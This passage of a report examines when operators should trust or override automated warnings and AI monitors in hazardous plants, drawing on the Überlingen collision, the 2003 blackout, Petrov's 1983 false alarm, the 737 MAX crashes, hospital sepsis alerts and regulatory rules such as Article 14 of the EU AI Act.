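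The BFU concluded that the only possible procedure was for the crew to follow TCAS immediately and then inform the controller. It argued that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. According to *Überlingen*, an article on the website of MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its regulations in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. Japan had asked for the same change in its report on a 2001 near-collision between two airliners, but published the report eleven days after the Überlingen accident. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the view of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that TCAS comes first except over fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

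This rule tells pilots to obey a machine that has one narrow task, its own measurements and a response they can practise. The crew also has no better information, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. In a plant, the automatic protection system comes closest to meeting these conditions. An AI monitor that diagnoses many kinds of fault from the plant's ordinary instruments meets few of them, so the rule is a poor argument for always obeying such a monitor.

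TCAS also differs from plant equipment because it gives two aircraft coordinated instructions. The Boeing's crew followed its instruction to descend, which was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. A control room could face a similar problem if an AI monitor advised both the operators and the field crew, and only one group followed the advice.

### The north-eastern blackout, 2003

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed without any warning, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. This continued for almost an hour and a half, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

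| Time | What happened | What people at FirstEnergy did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Operators don't notice that the alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | A line to the neighbouring company AEP disconnects briefly | When AEP calls at 14:32, operators say they have seen nothing |
| 14:54 | The backup computer for the alarms fails | Technical staff get an automatic page but don't tell the operators |
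| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | Operators don't know |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again with confirmation of the 14:27 event | An operator replies that there were no alarms, so he sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | Operators don't know |
| 15:41 | The line to AEP disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells technical staff that something is "seriously sick" |
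| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects | The failure spreads beyond Ohio |

The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

At first, only the alarm function stalled, and the rest of the system kept collecting mostly valid readings. If the operators had known this, they could have checked the screens by hand, although slowly, because some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The software had no alarm for its own failure. When technical staff restarted the main computer at 15:08, their checks showed that everything was running, but they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

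Telephone calls gave the operators information that was independent of the alarm system. Besides AEP, a nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 to report violent voltage swings. The operators began to suspect a fault, but thought it was outside their own system. One thought it might be "somebody else's problem". As late as 15:56, after the company had started sending staff to substations, someone there concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff". The operators were using the silent alarm system to judge the calls, even though the calls were evidence that it had failed.

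A power grid in this condition comes closest to a safe state when operators cut off some customers so that the remaining lines can carry the load. The Task Force estimates that by about 15:46 they would have had to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late. Its simulations indicate that cutting off customers before 15:41 would have prevented the loss of the fourth line. The operators therefore had about half an hour to act after the first line failed, but they did not learn that their alarms had stopped working until 15:42.

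They then discussed with technical staff whether to restart the whole system. They decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state and a restart would leave them with even fewer functions for an unknown time. An operator with a faulty AI monitor could face the same choice, which is easier if the monitor runs separately from the screens and controls.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid reliability body, traces the causes to people and organisations that had failed to act. It objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The alarm software had failed before, and the company had already decided to replace the system. The trees had grown into the power lines over several years.

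### Serpukhov-15, 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors would need most of that time to decide on a response, so he had only a few minutes to advise them.

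He reported a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

The radar was an independent indication, but a weak one at the time. It could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch, so it would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Petrov's strongest evidence was his knowledge of how an attack would probably begin, rather than an instrument reading. This gave him good grounds to doubt the alarm, but an enemy could have had a reason to launch five missiles first. He later said he had been about fifty-fifty on whether the alarm was real.

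It is hard to say what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the warning. Other officers and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have waited for radar data. The Soviet Union published no official investigation, and the story became widely known only in the 1990s, so it rests largely on his recollections.

His decision could also have been disastrous if he had been wrong, because reporting a real attack as a false alarm would have left Soviet leaders with much less warning time. Even so, that mistake was less likely to start a war than reporting an attack that wasn't happening. Both mistakes could have been catastrophic, so the usual threshold for shutting down a plant gives little guidance here.

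### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft tried to override a faulty system, MCAS, but had difficulty doing so. MCAS was software that pushed the nose down, and Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual. It relied on one of two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, without comparing their readings.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. Indonesian investigators found that its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift, and messages indicated that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. A few minutes later, the MCAS software began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column, but the software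 started again five seconds after each correction. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the copilot, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The copilot's instruments were working normally and only the captain's column was shaking, which gave the crew independent evidence that a sensor was faulty. But these signs did not reveal that hidden software was using the sensor to move the aircraft's tail. A message that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but it did not work on that aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

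Another crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before and met the same fault. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, they used two switches to cut power to the motor moving the tail, then flew on to Jakarta by hand. Using the switches was a step in an existing checklist for a runaway motor. However, the crew's written report did not mention the shaking column or the switches, so the next crew did not learn how they had handled the fault.

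After the accident, Boeing and the US aviation authority told pilots about the fault and how to respond. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. The pilots used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They appear to have switched the power back on to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

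Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had reproduced the movement alone, without the shaking column and other alerts that a failed sensor would also cause. Tests of an AI monitor that can act on a plant should therefore include the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. They should also require operators to take back control physically, because switching off the software may leave them with a valve that is hard to move by hand.

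### How the cases compare

The table sorts the cases by whether the machine was right and what people did about it.

| Case | Machine | People | Independent indication | Towards the safe state? | Was the right choice knowable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Right | Overrode it | Several instruments | No, away from it | Yes, but training pointed the other way |
| Überlingen, Tupolev | Right | Overrode it | TCAS itself, independent of the controller | Neither direction was safe by itself | Only with better training on TCAS |
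| Ohio blackout | Wrong (silent) | Relied on it | Telephone calls | No, they took no action | Yes, once the calls began to agree |
| Serpukhov-15 | Wrong | Overrode it | None that was useful in time | Yes, away from retaliation | No, only a judgement of what was likely |
| 737 MAX | Wrong | Overrode it, but could not keep control | Copilot's instruments | Yes, towards level flight | The faulty sensor, yes. The cause of the dive, not clearly on the first flight |

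An independent indication was available in most of the cases, but people often explained it away. At Three Mile Island and in Ohio, they decided early what was happening and then interpreted each new clue to fit. More time didn't correct this. The two crews with the most time, an hour or more, still acted too late, while Petrov made a good judgement in minutes. Bringing in somebody who has not yet formed an opinion may help. The telephone call to Three Mile Island is a possible example, although nobody can be sure that it led to the valve's closure.

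A preference for the safe state would have helped most at Three Mile Island, where the operators only had to leave the pumps running. It would also have helped in Ohio, but the operators would first have needed to suspect that they were in danger. The aircrews had no equivalent of a shutdown. The Tupolev's crew could not have made the flight safe by choosing the manoeuvre that looked more cautious, and the 737 pilots knew they had to keep the nose up but did not know what was forcing it down.

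The cases also don't support a general rule of trusting either people or machines. Overriding the machine was right at Serpukhov-15 and on the 737 MAX, and wrong at Three Mile Island and Überlingen. The machines at Three Mile Island and Überlingen each had a narrow safety task and acted on a direct measurement, the pressure in the reactor or the position of another aircraft. But MCAS, on the 737 MAX, also had a narrow task, and it failed because it relied on one bad sensor. A simple automatic system therefore deserves trust only if its measurement is sound.

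### Hindsight and missing successes

These five cases can't show how often people are right to override a machine. Investigators mostly study accidents, so they see the overrides that ended badly. Suppose operators overrode a machine 1,000 times and were right 990 times. If the other ten led to accidents and investigators examined only those, every override in their reports would be a mistake.

Successful overrides often leave little trace. The Lion Air crew that landed safely is known mainly because the same aircraft crashed the next day, and Petrov's story might have stayed secret if the Soviet Union had survived. Correct obedience is even less visible, because there is little to investigate when a crew follows a TCAS instruction and passes safely. The table has no case in which the machine was right, everyone followed it and the event ended safely, although this may be the most common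 outcome. Records of routine use include these uneventful cases, so they are a better source for estimating how often each outcome occurs.

In hindsight, an investigator who knows that a valve was stuck can pick out the hot drain pipe from about 100 alarms, but the operators had to judge it without knowing which readings mattered. It is fairer to ask how often the same clue had appeared when nothing was wrong. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island had seen readings of about 198°F, and sometimes just over 200°F, in normal operation, so the procedure's 200°F limit had become nearly useless as a warning. But 285°F was a much stronger clue, and the crew should have looked into it.

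The Ohio clues may also look more obvious now than they did then. AEP had working alarms and a technician who confirmed that the line had disconnected, yet its staff decided at 15:20 to treat some of their own evidence as a "fluke". The FirstEnergy operators had less information, which makes their error easier to understand. The BFU likewise found the Tupolev captain's decision understandable from his point of view, though it listed the manoeuvre as an immediate cause of the accident.

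Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Petrov is famous for good judgement, but he would have had the same evidence and made the same argument if the missiles had been real. Judging a decision by its outcome could teach operators the wrong lesson, especially when they were lucky.

Investigators' findings about equipment are usually firmer than their findings about people. The President's Commission could calculate what the emergency pumps would have done, and the Task Force could simulate the grid with fewer customers connected. But investigators cannot test whether the Tupolev's captain would have climbed without the controller's instruction. Experts can disagree about such questions even with full recordings, as Ethiopian and American investigators did over how much the crew's handling contributed to the second 737 MAX crash.

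## Warnings and overrides in systems now in use

Warnings that people rightly ignored appear in records of routine use, but AI monitors in hazardous plants are too new to have many such records. Most of the useful figures therefore come from hospitals and airlines, which have recorded thousands of warnings and what people did next.

### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants took up AI quickly in 2026, mostly to search records, prepare documents for the government and look up how staff solved similar problems in the past. According to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, IEEE Spectrum reported in October that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year and most did.

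The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened it in August to North American plants that belong to three industry bodies. NIVA answers questions in plain language, cites the source records, and finds reports of similar events at other plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to get through masses of documents. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says that machines should not make decisions that could affect operations, and he expects people to stay involved in running plants for a very long time. But the company is developing a troubleshooting function and plans to pilot it in late 2026. If a crew used that function during a fault, NIVA would become part of Bye's control loop.

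Nuclearn's Equipment AI, launched in July, combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers tell a nuisance alarm from a real fault (Nuclearn, 2026). The company says the product is live at "several" plants and has significantly improved response times. It doesn't report those times, the false-alarm rate or how often engineers rejected a diagnosis, so outsiders can't judge the claim. The launch statement is also about the stream of minor alarms on a routine day, when engineers have time to look things up.

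*Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, an article by the consultancy Verdantix, describes how AI at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged badly calibrated sensors before they triggered costly power reductions. The plant's owner, Constellation, expects to save $80 million over three years by extending the system to its other plants. That figure is a forecast, and it doesn't show how many healthy sensors the software flagged.

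The Ascó nuclear plant in Spain uses cameras and image-recognition software to detect floating algae in the open channel that supplies its cooling water. Algae can build up there and affect the cooling systems, so the software alerts the operations team, which removes it. According to World Nuclear News' *Algae early-warning system aims to offer safety, operational benefits* (2026), the system detected 710 mats of algae in 144 days, about five a day. Some were smaller than a square metre and hard for a person to spot.

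The developers have not reported how many alerts were false or how many mats the software missed. Those numbers should be easy to collect, because someone can walk to the channel and look. With five detections a day, staff would also learn within weeks how much to trust the system.

### Software that acts on a process

A few industrial sites let AI adjust equipment directly. In early 2022, software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, operated valves in the distillation section of a chemical plant for 35 days in a row, and the plant's owner adopted it permanently the following year. Bye considers this kind of routine control tolerable.

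*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings for the cooling equipment. It discards choices when its uncertainty is too high, and the local control system checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the ordinary control rules then take over.

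Data centre operators who switch the AI off don't have to run the cooling by hand, so doubt about the software is enough reason to do it. The second 737 MAX crew had no such fallback. This feature is worth copying, even though an overheated data centre is far less dangerous than an overheated reactor.

### Hospital alerts

Sepsis, a reaction to infection, can kill within hours or days, and treatment works better if it starts early. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely. Some of this software learns from data, as an AI monitor does.

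Most of a system's warnings can be wrong. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one product on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The product would have given a warning in 6,971 of them, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of those, or 12%. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of the total. Someone who dismissed every warning would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed the 843 correct warnings.

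Other software has done better. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) describes a system at five American hospitals that caught 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors and other qualified staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. A doctor may reject an alert because the patient is well, because the signs have another cause, or because the signs of sepsis are not yet clear, so the other 62% were not all mistakes by the software or the staff.

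In a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, Adams and colleagues (2022) compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert got a later response or none. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with early confirmation. The study was not randomised, however. Staff may confirm alerts faster for patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise, or on wards that give better care anyway, and the adjustment may not fully account for these differences.

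Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, tested a system in which specially trained nurses in a remote centre reviewed the alerts first and contacted the ward only about those that seemed to need action. As the system spread to more hospitals, deaths within 30 days of an alert were about 16% lower, in relative terms, than among similar patients at hospitals without it. Having a second person filter alerts takes time, which a hospital usually has when the software predicts deterioration hours ahead. A control room with ten minutes to act might manage it only if that person were already watching.

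None of these studies shows how often staff were right to dismiss an alert. The best evidence on that comes from simpler alerts about prescriptions, such as warnings that two drugs interact. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues reviewed about 2,400 alerts that staff had overridden and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Harm or potential harm followed about 16% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with about 3% of the appropriate ones. The reviewers could identify the inappropriate overrides only by examining cases one at a time.

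### Collision-avoidance instructions

Since the Überlingen collision, the rule has been clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, but they often respond late or weakly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways.

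The stricter method measures how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending eight seconds after the instruction. FlightGlobal, citing the study's first edition, reported that by this measure pilots followed 38% of instructions correctly, failed to follow 24% and did the opposite of 33%. The second method allows for the time a pilot needs to react and the aircraft needs to change speed. By this measure, pilots responded correctly to 55% of instructions, weakly to 31%, excessively to 4%, in the opposite direction to 1% and not at all to 9%.

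The pilots' actions were the same in both sets of results, but the two methods differed in how they allowed for the time needed to react and change the aircraft's vertical speed. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or about 8 feet per second every second. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute (35 feet per second) and the pilot responds to an instruction to level off exactly as TCAS assumes, the climb rate falls by 24 feet per second by the eighth second. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, so the stricter method can count a perfect response as a wrong one.

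Even by the more lenient method, pilots correctly followed only 30% of instructions to climb and 34% of instructions to descend, compared with 62% to 69% of instructions to level off. A poor response seems to matter most when the instruction is to climb or descend. The table gives the average vertical distance between the two aircraft at their closest point, for encounters in which they came within one nautical mile horizontally.

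| Pilot's response | Told to climb | Told to descend |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 ft (2 cases) | 393 ft (5 cases) |
| Too weak | No cases | 336 ft (3 cases) |
| No response | 297 ft (17 cases) | 250 ft (9 cases) |
| Opposite | 129 ft (1 case) | 69 ft (1 case) |

In one of the encounters without a response, the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically. The table covers few encounters, and they may have differed from the start, so it can't show how much distance each pilot gained by complying. But the order is what one would expect. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS picks the gentlest instruction that it predicts will keep the aircraft at least 400 feet apart. A pilot who only partly complies therefore reduces an already small margin.

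Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots did not fully follow the instructions. Instructions to level off made up 64% of the total in the first edition, and pilots who received them may have been waiting to reach the height their controller had given. Controllers often tell two aircraft to level off 1,000 feet apart, and TCAS intervenes because they are approaching those heights quickly. A pilot who already intends to level off has information TCAS lacks and is usually right to wait, provided the other pilot also levels off in time.

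Pilots may also think they can see the other aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' association said that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on its display, and that crews should always follow the instruction. An indication that seems to be an independent check on a warning may therefore be evidence about something else.

Published figures for incorrect responses vary widely. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an earlier study in which 23% of responses were in the opposite direction to the instruction, though some of those pilots may have been flying by sight. Airbus puts incorrect responses at over 40%, and has tried to change the equipment as well as the training. One function reduces the number of instructions in crowded airspace, which removes a reason to distrust the system. Another makes instructions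 easier to obey by helping the crew fly the manoeuvre. Both aims would be sensible for a plant too.

### An automatic landing that the pilots left alone

On December 20, 2025, a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency system then took over, chose an airport near Denver, flew there and landed. This was the system's first use in a real emergency. It can start by itself after a loss of pressure, because pilots without oxygen may pass out.

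These pilots were conscious and could have cancelled it. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator as saying they left it on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system was "all-or-nothing". They monitored it and stood ready to take back the controls. One of its radio messages gave 19 minutes to landing, so they had far longer to change their minds than a crew responding to a TCAS instruction.

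The choice was less clearly safe than the landing suggests. Garmin designed the system, called Autoland, for use when the pilot is incapacitated, and The Air Current reports that this allowed the company to certify it to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Even a fairly unreliable system is much better than none if the pilot is unconscious, but with two healthy pilots on board, it has to be compared with their own flying. Autoland also cannot abandon a landing and go around, and the flight manual supplement does not mention this, so the pilots were supervising the system without all the information they needed to do it well.

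Its all-or-nothing design also made a false message hard to correct. The system kept falsely announcing "pilot incapacitation", and a pilot said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. To correct the message on the tower's own frequency, the crew would apparently have had to give up the automatic landing. A plant monitor that isolates a leak and also reports its diagnosis to the field crew should let operators correct the report without reopening the valves.

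Autoland follows fixed steps and doesn't learn from data. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, so more cases will follow. This case can't show whether the pilots would have landed safely by hand. The US aviation authority has said it is investigating.

### What an override rate leaves out

Managers can easily count how often staff dismiss warnings, and a high rate seems worrying. In this invented example, two plants have the same dismissal rate.

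| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dismissed | 900 | 900 |
| Acted on and true | 90 | 90 |
| Acted on and false | 10 | 10 |
| Dismissed and true | 10 | 310 |
| Dismissed and false | 890 | 590 |

The crews at Plant A and Plant B both override 90% of warnings, and 90% of the warnings they act on are true. But 99% of Plant A's overrides are correct, compared with only 66% of Plant B's. The difference appears only in the overridden warnings, which are the least likely to be reviewed.

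If staff dismiss a fraction *r* of warnings and a fraction *s* are true, then wrongly dismissed warnings make up at least *r* + *s* − 1 of the total (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *r* and *s*. At Plant B, where 40% of warnings are true, at least 30% of all warnings must be wrongly dismissed, whoever makes the decisions. At Plant A, where 10% are true, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If staff dismissed 90% of the warnings from the Michigan sepsis software, it would be between 2% and 12%, which could result from excellent judgement or from dismissing warnings at random.

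A crew can be right in 99% of its dismissals and still have the wrong policy if ignoring a real fault costs far more than a needless shutdown. Suppose a needless shutdown costs *C* and ignoring a real fault costs 1,000*C*. Plant A's ten wrong dismissals then cost 10,000*C*, while shutting down for all 900 warnings would have cost 890*C*, so the crew should have shut down every time. If ignoring a real fault costs only 5*C*, the ten mistakes cost 50*C*, and dismissing the warnings was the better policy.

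It can be hard to establish whether a dismissed warning was correct. A patient may recover after a dismissed alert because there was no sepsis, or because another doctor started antibiotics an hour later for a different reason. At a plant, the automatic protection system may stop a fault that the crew ignored. Warnings that people act on can be hard to judge too. If early treatment prevents an illness from developing, or a climb keeps two aircraft apart, the record may look just like that of a false alarm. Checking is easier at plants, where engineers can inspect a pipe after a shutdown to find out whether it was leaking.

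An override rate also leaves out misses, such as the Michigan software's 1,709 patients.

### Which records resemble a plant emergency

TCAS comes closest to the reactor case in stakes and time pressure. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), it instructs pilots about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and hundreds of people may die if the response is wrong. The European recordings contain about one warning for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flew 700 hours a year in that airspace would get one roughly every ten years. Leak warnings on the cooling loop would also be rare, so pilots and reactor operators both have to respond correctly to something they have mostly met in training.

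Pilots' compliance figures are discouraging for plants. Pilots have a single rule, a spoken instruction and one simple manoeuvre, yet they followed only about a third of the climb and descend instructions correctly. A plant whose safety depended on its crew carrying out a shutdown within seconds would need better compliance than that, even though the crew would face a more complicated diagnosis. The comparison is weaker for a slow leak, which leaves the crew more time.

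Hospitals are a closer match in the kind of software they use and in how ambiguous its warnings are, since a fever, like a falling pressure, can have several causes. But hospital staff usually have hours to respond, and they can examine the patient and repeat a blood test. Giving antibiotics to a patient who didn't need them is also much less serious than stopping a reactor. Because hospital staff see alerts every day, their records are better evidence of how too many false alerts affect a crew than of how a crew would respond to its first warning in years.

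## What regulators and standards require of human oversight

Pilots have a clear rule for when an air traffic controller and a collision-avoidance system give conflicting instructions, but no regulator has given plant operators an equivalent rule for an AI monitor. Existing rules cover who may override a machine, when designers can rely on a person to act, and how much an alarm counts towards a plant's safety. Most record the judgement of engineers and lawyers, often after an accident, and few rest on experiments. They are therefore better evidence of what experts agreed on than of whether operators can do what the rules expect.

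### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this requirement, in Article 14, as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

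- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

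Switching off the AI does not shut down the plant. If operators switch off a monitor that only gives advice, a leaking cooling loop will keep leaking. If the AI controls a valve, switching it off may leave the valve where it is, which could be the wrong position. Operators therefore need one control that disconnects the AI and another that shuts down the plant and works without the AI.

Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection, since the students whom Skitka taught to guard against it still followed many wrong instructions.

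The Act doesn't cover every control room. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, so an AI monitor at a nuclear power station could qualify as high-risk. Chemical manufacturing isn't on the list, but the Act may still cover a chemical plant's monitor if the monitor is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as some pressure equipment.

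The term "safety component" is also open to interpretation. It means a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, but excludes parts that the infrastructure needs to function. A learned controller that keeps a tank level steady might therefore fall outside the definition. The owner of an advisory monitor could also argue that its failure endangers nobody, because the automatic protection system remains in place.

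None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for safety parts of regulated products. So there is no record yet of whether plants can meet Article 14 or whether meeting it makes them safer.

### The first minutes of a reactor accident

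Long before AI, nuclear engineers left the first minutes of an emergency to automatic equipment. When they analyse a reactor design, they assume that operators do nothing useful for a set time after an accident begins. This is commonly thirty minutes for actions in the control room, though older American designs often used ten. These figures are cautious conventions rather than measurements of how long any particular task takes.

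Suppose a leak in the cooling loop would cause damage after eight minutes. Under a 30-minute convention, the designer can't rely on the crew to shut the plant down in time, so the plant needs an automatic shutdown however good the AI monitor's warnings are. If the damage would take 40 minutes, the designer may rely on the crew, but still has to show that the crew would notice the leak and have time to respond.

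The convention limits what designers may rely on, but it doesn't prevent operators from acting. At Three Mile Island, an operator cut back the emergency pumps about four and a half minutes into the accident. His mistake could still harm a plant designed to require no action from him in those minutes.

IEEE 603, a standard that US regulations incorporate, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. The equipment may then return to normal only if an operator deliberately resets it. The standard also requires that operators be able to start the protective action manually.

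Since Three Mile Island, emergency procedures have also set conditions for turning off emergency cooling. At reactors designed by Westinghouse, operators may turn it off only if the coolant is well below its boiling point, its pressure is steady or rising, there is a working way to remove heat, and the pressurizer contains enough water. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level was high but the pressure was falling, so operators following these conditions would have kept the pumps running. The conditions are a well-founded model for override criteria because they came from a known accident and engineers can check each one against the physics of the reactor. They work less well if the instruments used to check them are wrong.

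The US regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a nuclear plant's licensee to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent alternative within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

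The NRC adopted this provision in 1983 because written conditions can't anticipate every emergency. That legal judgement doesn't depend on evidence that people improvise well. Operators usually don't need the exemption to override an AI monitor, because dismissing a leak warning or shutting down against the monitor's advice usually breaks no licence condition. If following the monitor's advice would break one, a senior operator would have to approve the action.

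### Credit for responding to an alarm

To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers in the process industries list the independent safeguards between a fault and the accident, then estimate how often each would fail when needed. They usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, which lowers the estimated accident rate by a factor of ten. IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic protection in process plants, allows no more than this tenfold reduction for a safeguard that runs on the ordinary control system, as most alarms do. EEMUA 191 allows a larger reduction only for alarms built to safety-system standards, and advises against ever assuming that a person will fail less often than one time in a hundred.

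For example, suppose a dangerous leak would happen once in ten years, and the company will tolerate one resulting accident in 100,000 years. The safeguards together then have to lower the rate by a factor of 10,000. If the operator's response to an alarm provides a factor of 10, the automatic protection system has to provide a factor of 1,000.

Adding an AI monitor doesn't entitle the company to claim a second tenfold reduction in risk and install a less reliable protection system. If the monitor reads the same gauges as the alarm and warns the same crew, one bad gauge or one overloaded crew could make both ineffective. The company also can't claim credit for an alarm that depends on the equipment that failed. In the plant simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz, this would rule out credit for a high-pressure alarm fed by the faulty gauge.

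Engineers have agreed on one failure in ten as a round number, but it may be too optimistic for an AI monitor. If the crew dismissed half of the true warnings because most warnings were false, their response would reduce the risk by a factor of two at best. In the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of the students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Trained operators may do better, but a company could test its own crews instead of assuming so. To show with 95% confidence that its crews respond correctly at least nine times in ten, it would need 29 realistic drills in a row without a failure.

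### The position of the nuclear regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out AI principles shared by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US NRC. It contains no requirements or guidance, and approval by one regulator doesn't bind the others.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, they also separate uses by whether people can check the output before anyone acts on it. People usually can when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system. When AI controls or protects the plant, people may be able to check its output but not in time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm. A monitor on the cooling loop could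 fall into either group, depending on how fast the loop is leaking.

The three regulators say that no method exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail, so confidence has to come from the equipment around it, such as conventional controls that keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. They prefer the simplest technology that can do the job. For an AI that gives advice in a control room, they suggest the company start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what those standards don't cover, and find ways to manage the remaining risk.

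The regulators also explain why AI may be harder to oversee than older equipment. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and usually recognise a bad instrument by comparing it with another. They can't do the same with an AI whose reasoning is hidden, so they may doubt it needlessly or stop checking it. Companies should work out how operators will recognise that they need to step in, how they will take control, and when they can return control to the AI, which is easy to forget. If operators disconnect a monitor because of a bad gauge, somebody has to confirm that the gauge is fixed before reconnecting the monitor.

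ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how British regulators and companies examined two proposed uses of AI, neither of them in a control room. One would inspect radiographs of welds. A radiographer would review every image the AI marked as having a serious defect, but only a sample of the images it cleared. The other would help characterise and sort nuclear waste. Its image recognition currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to find, and a separate radiation detector checks the items it picks out.

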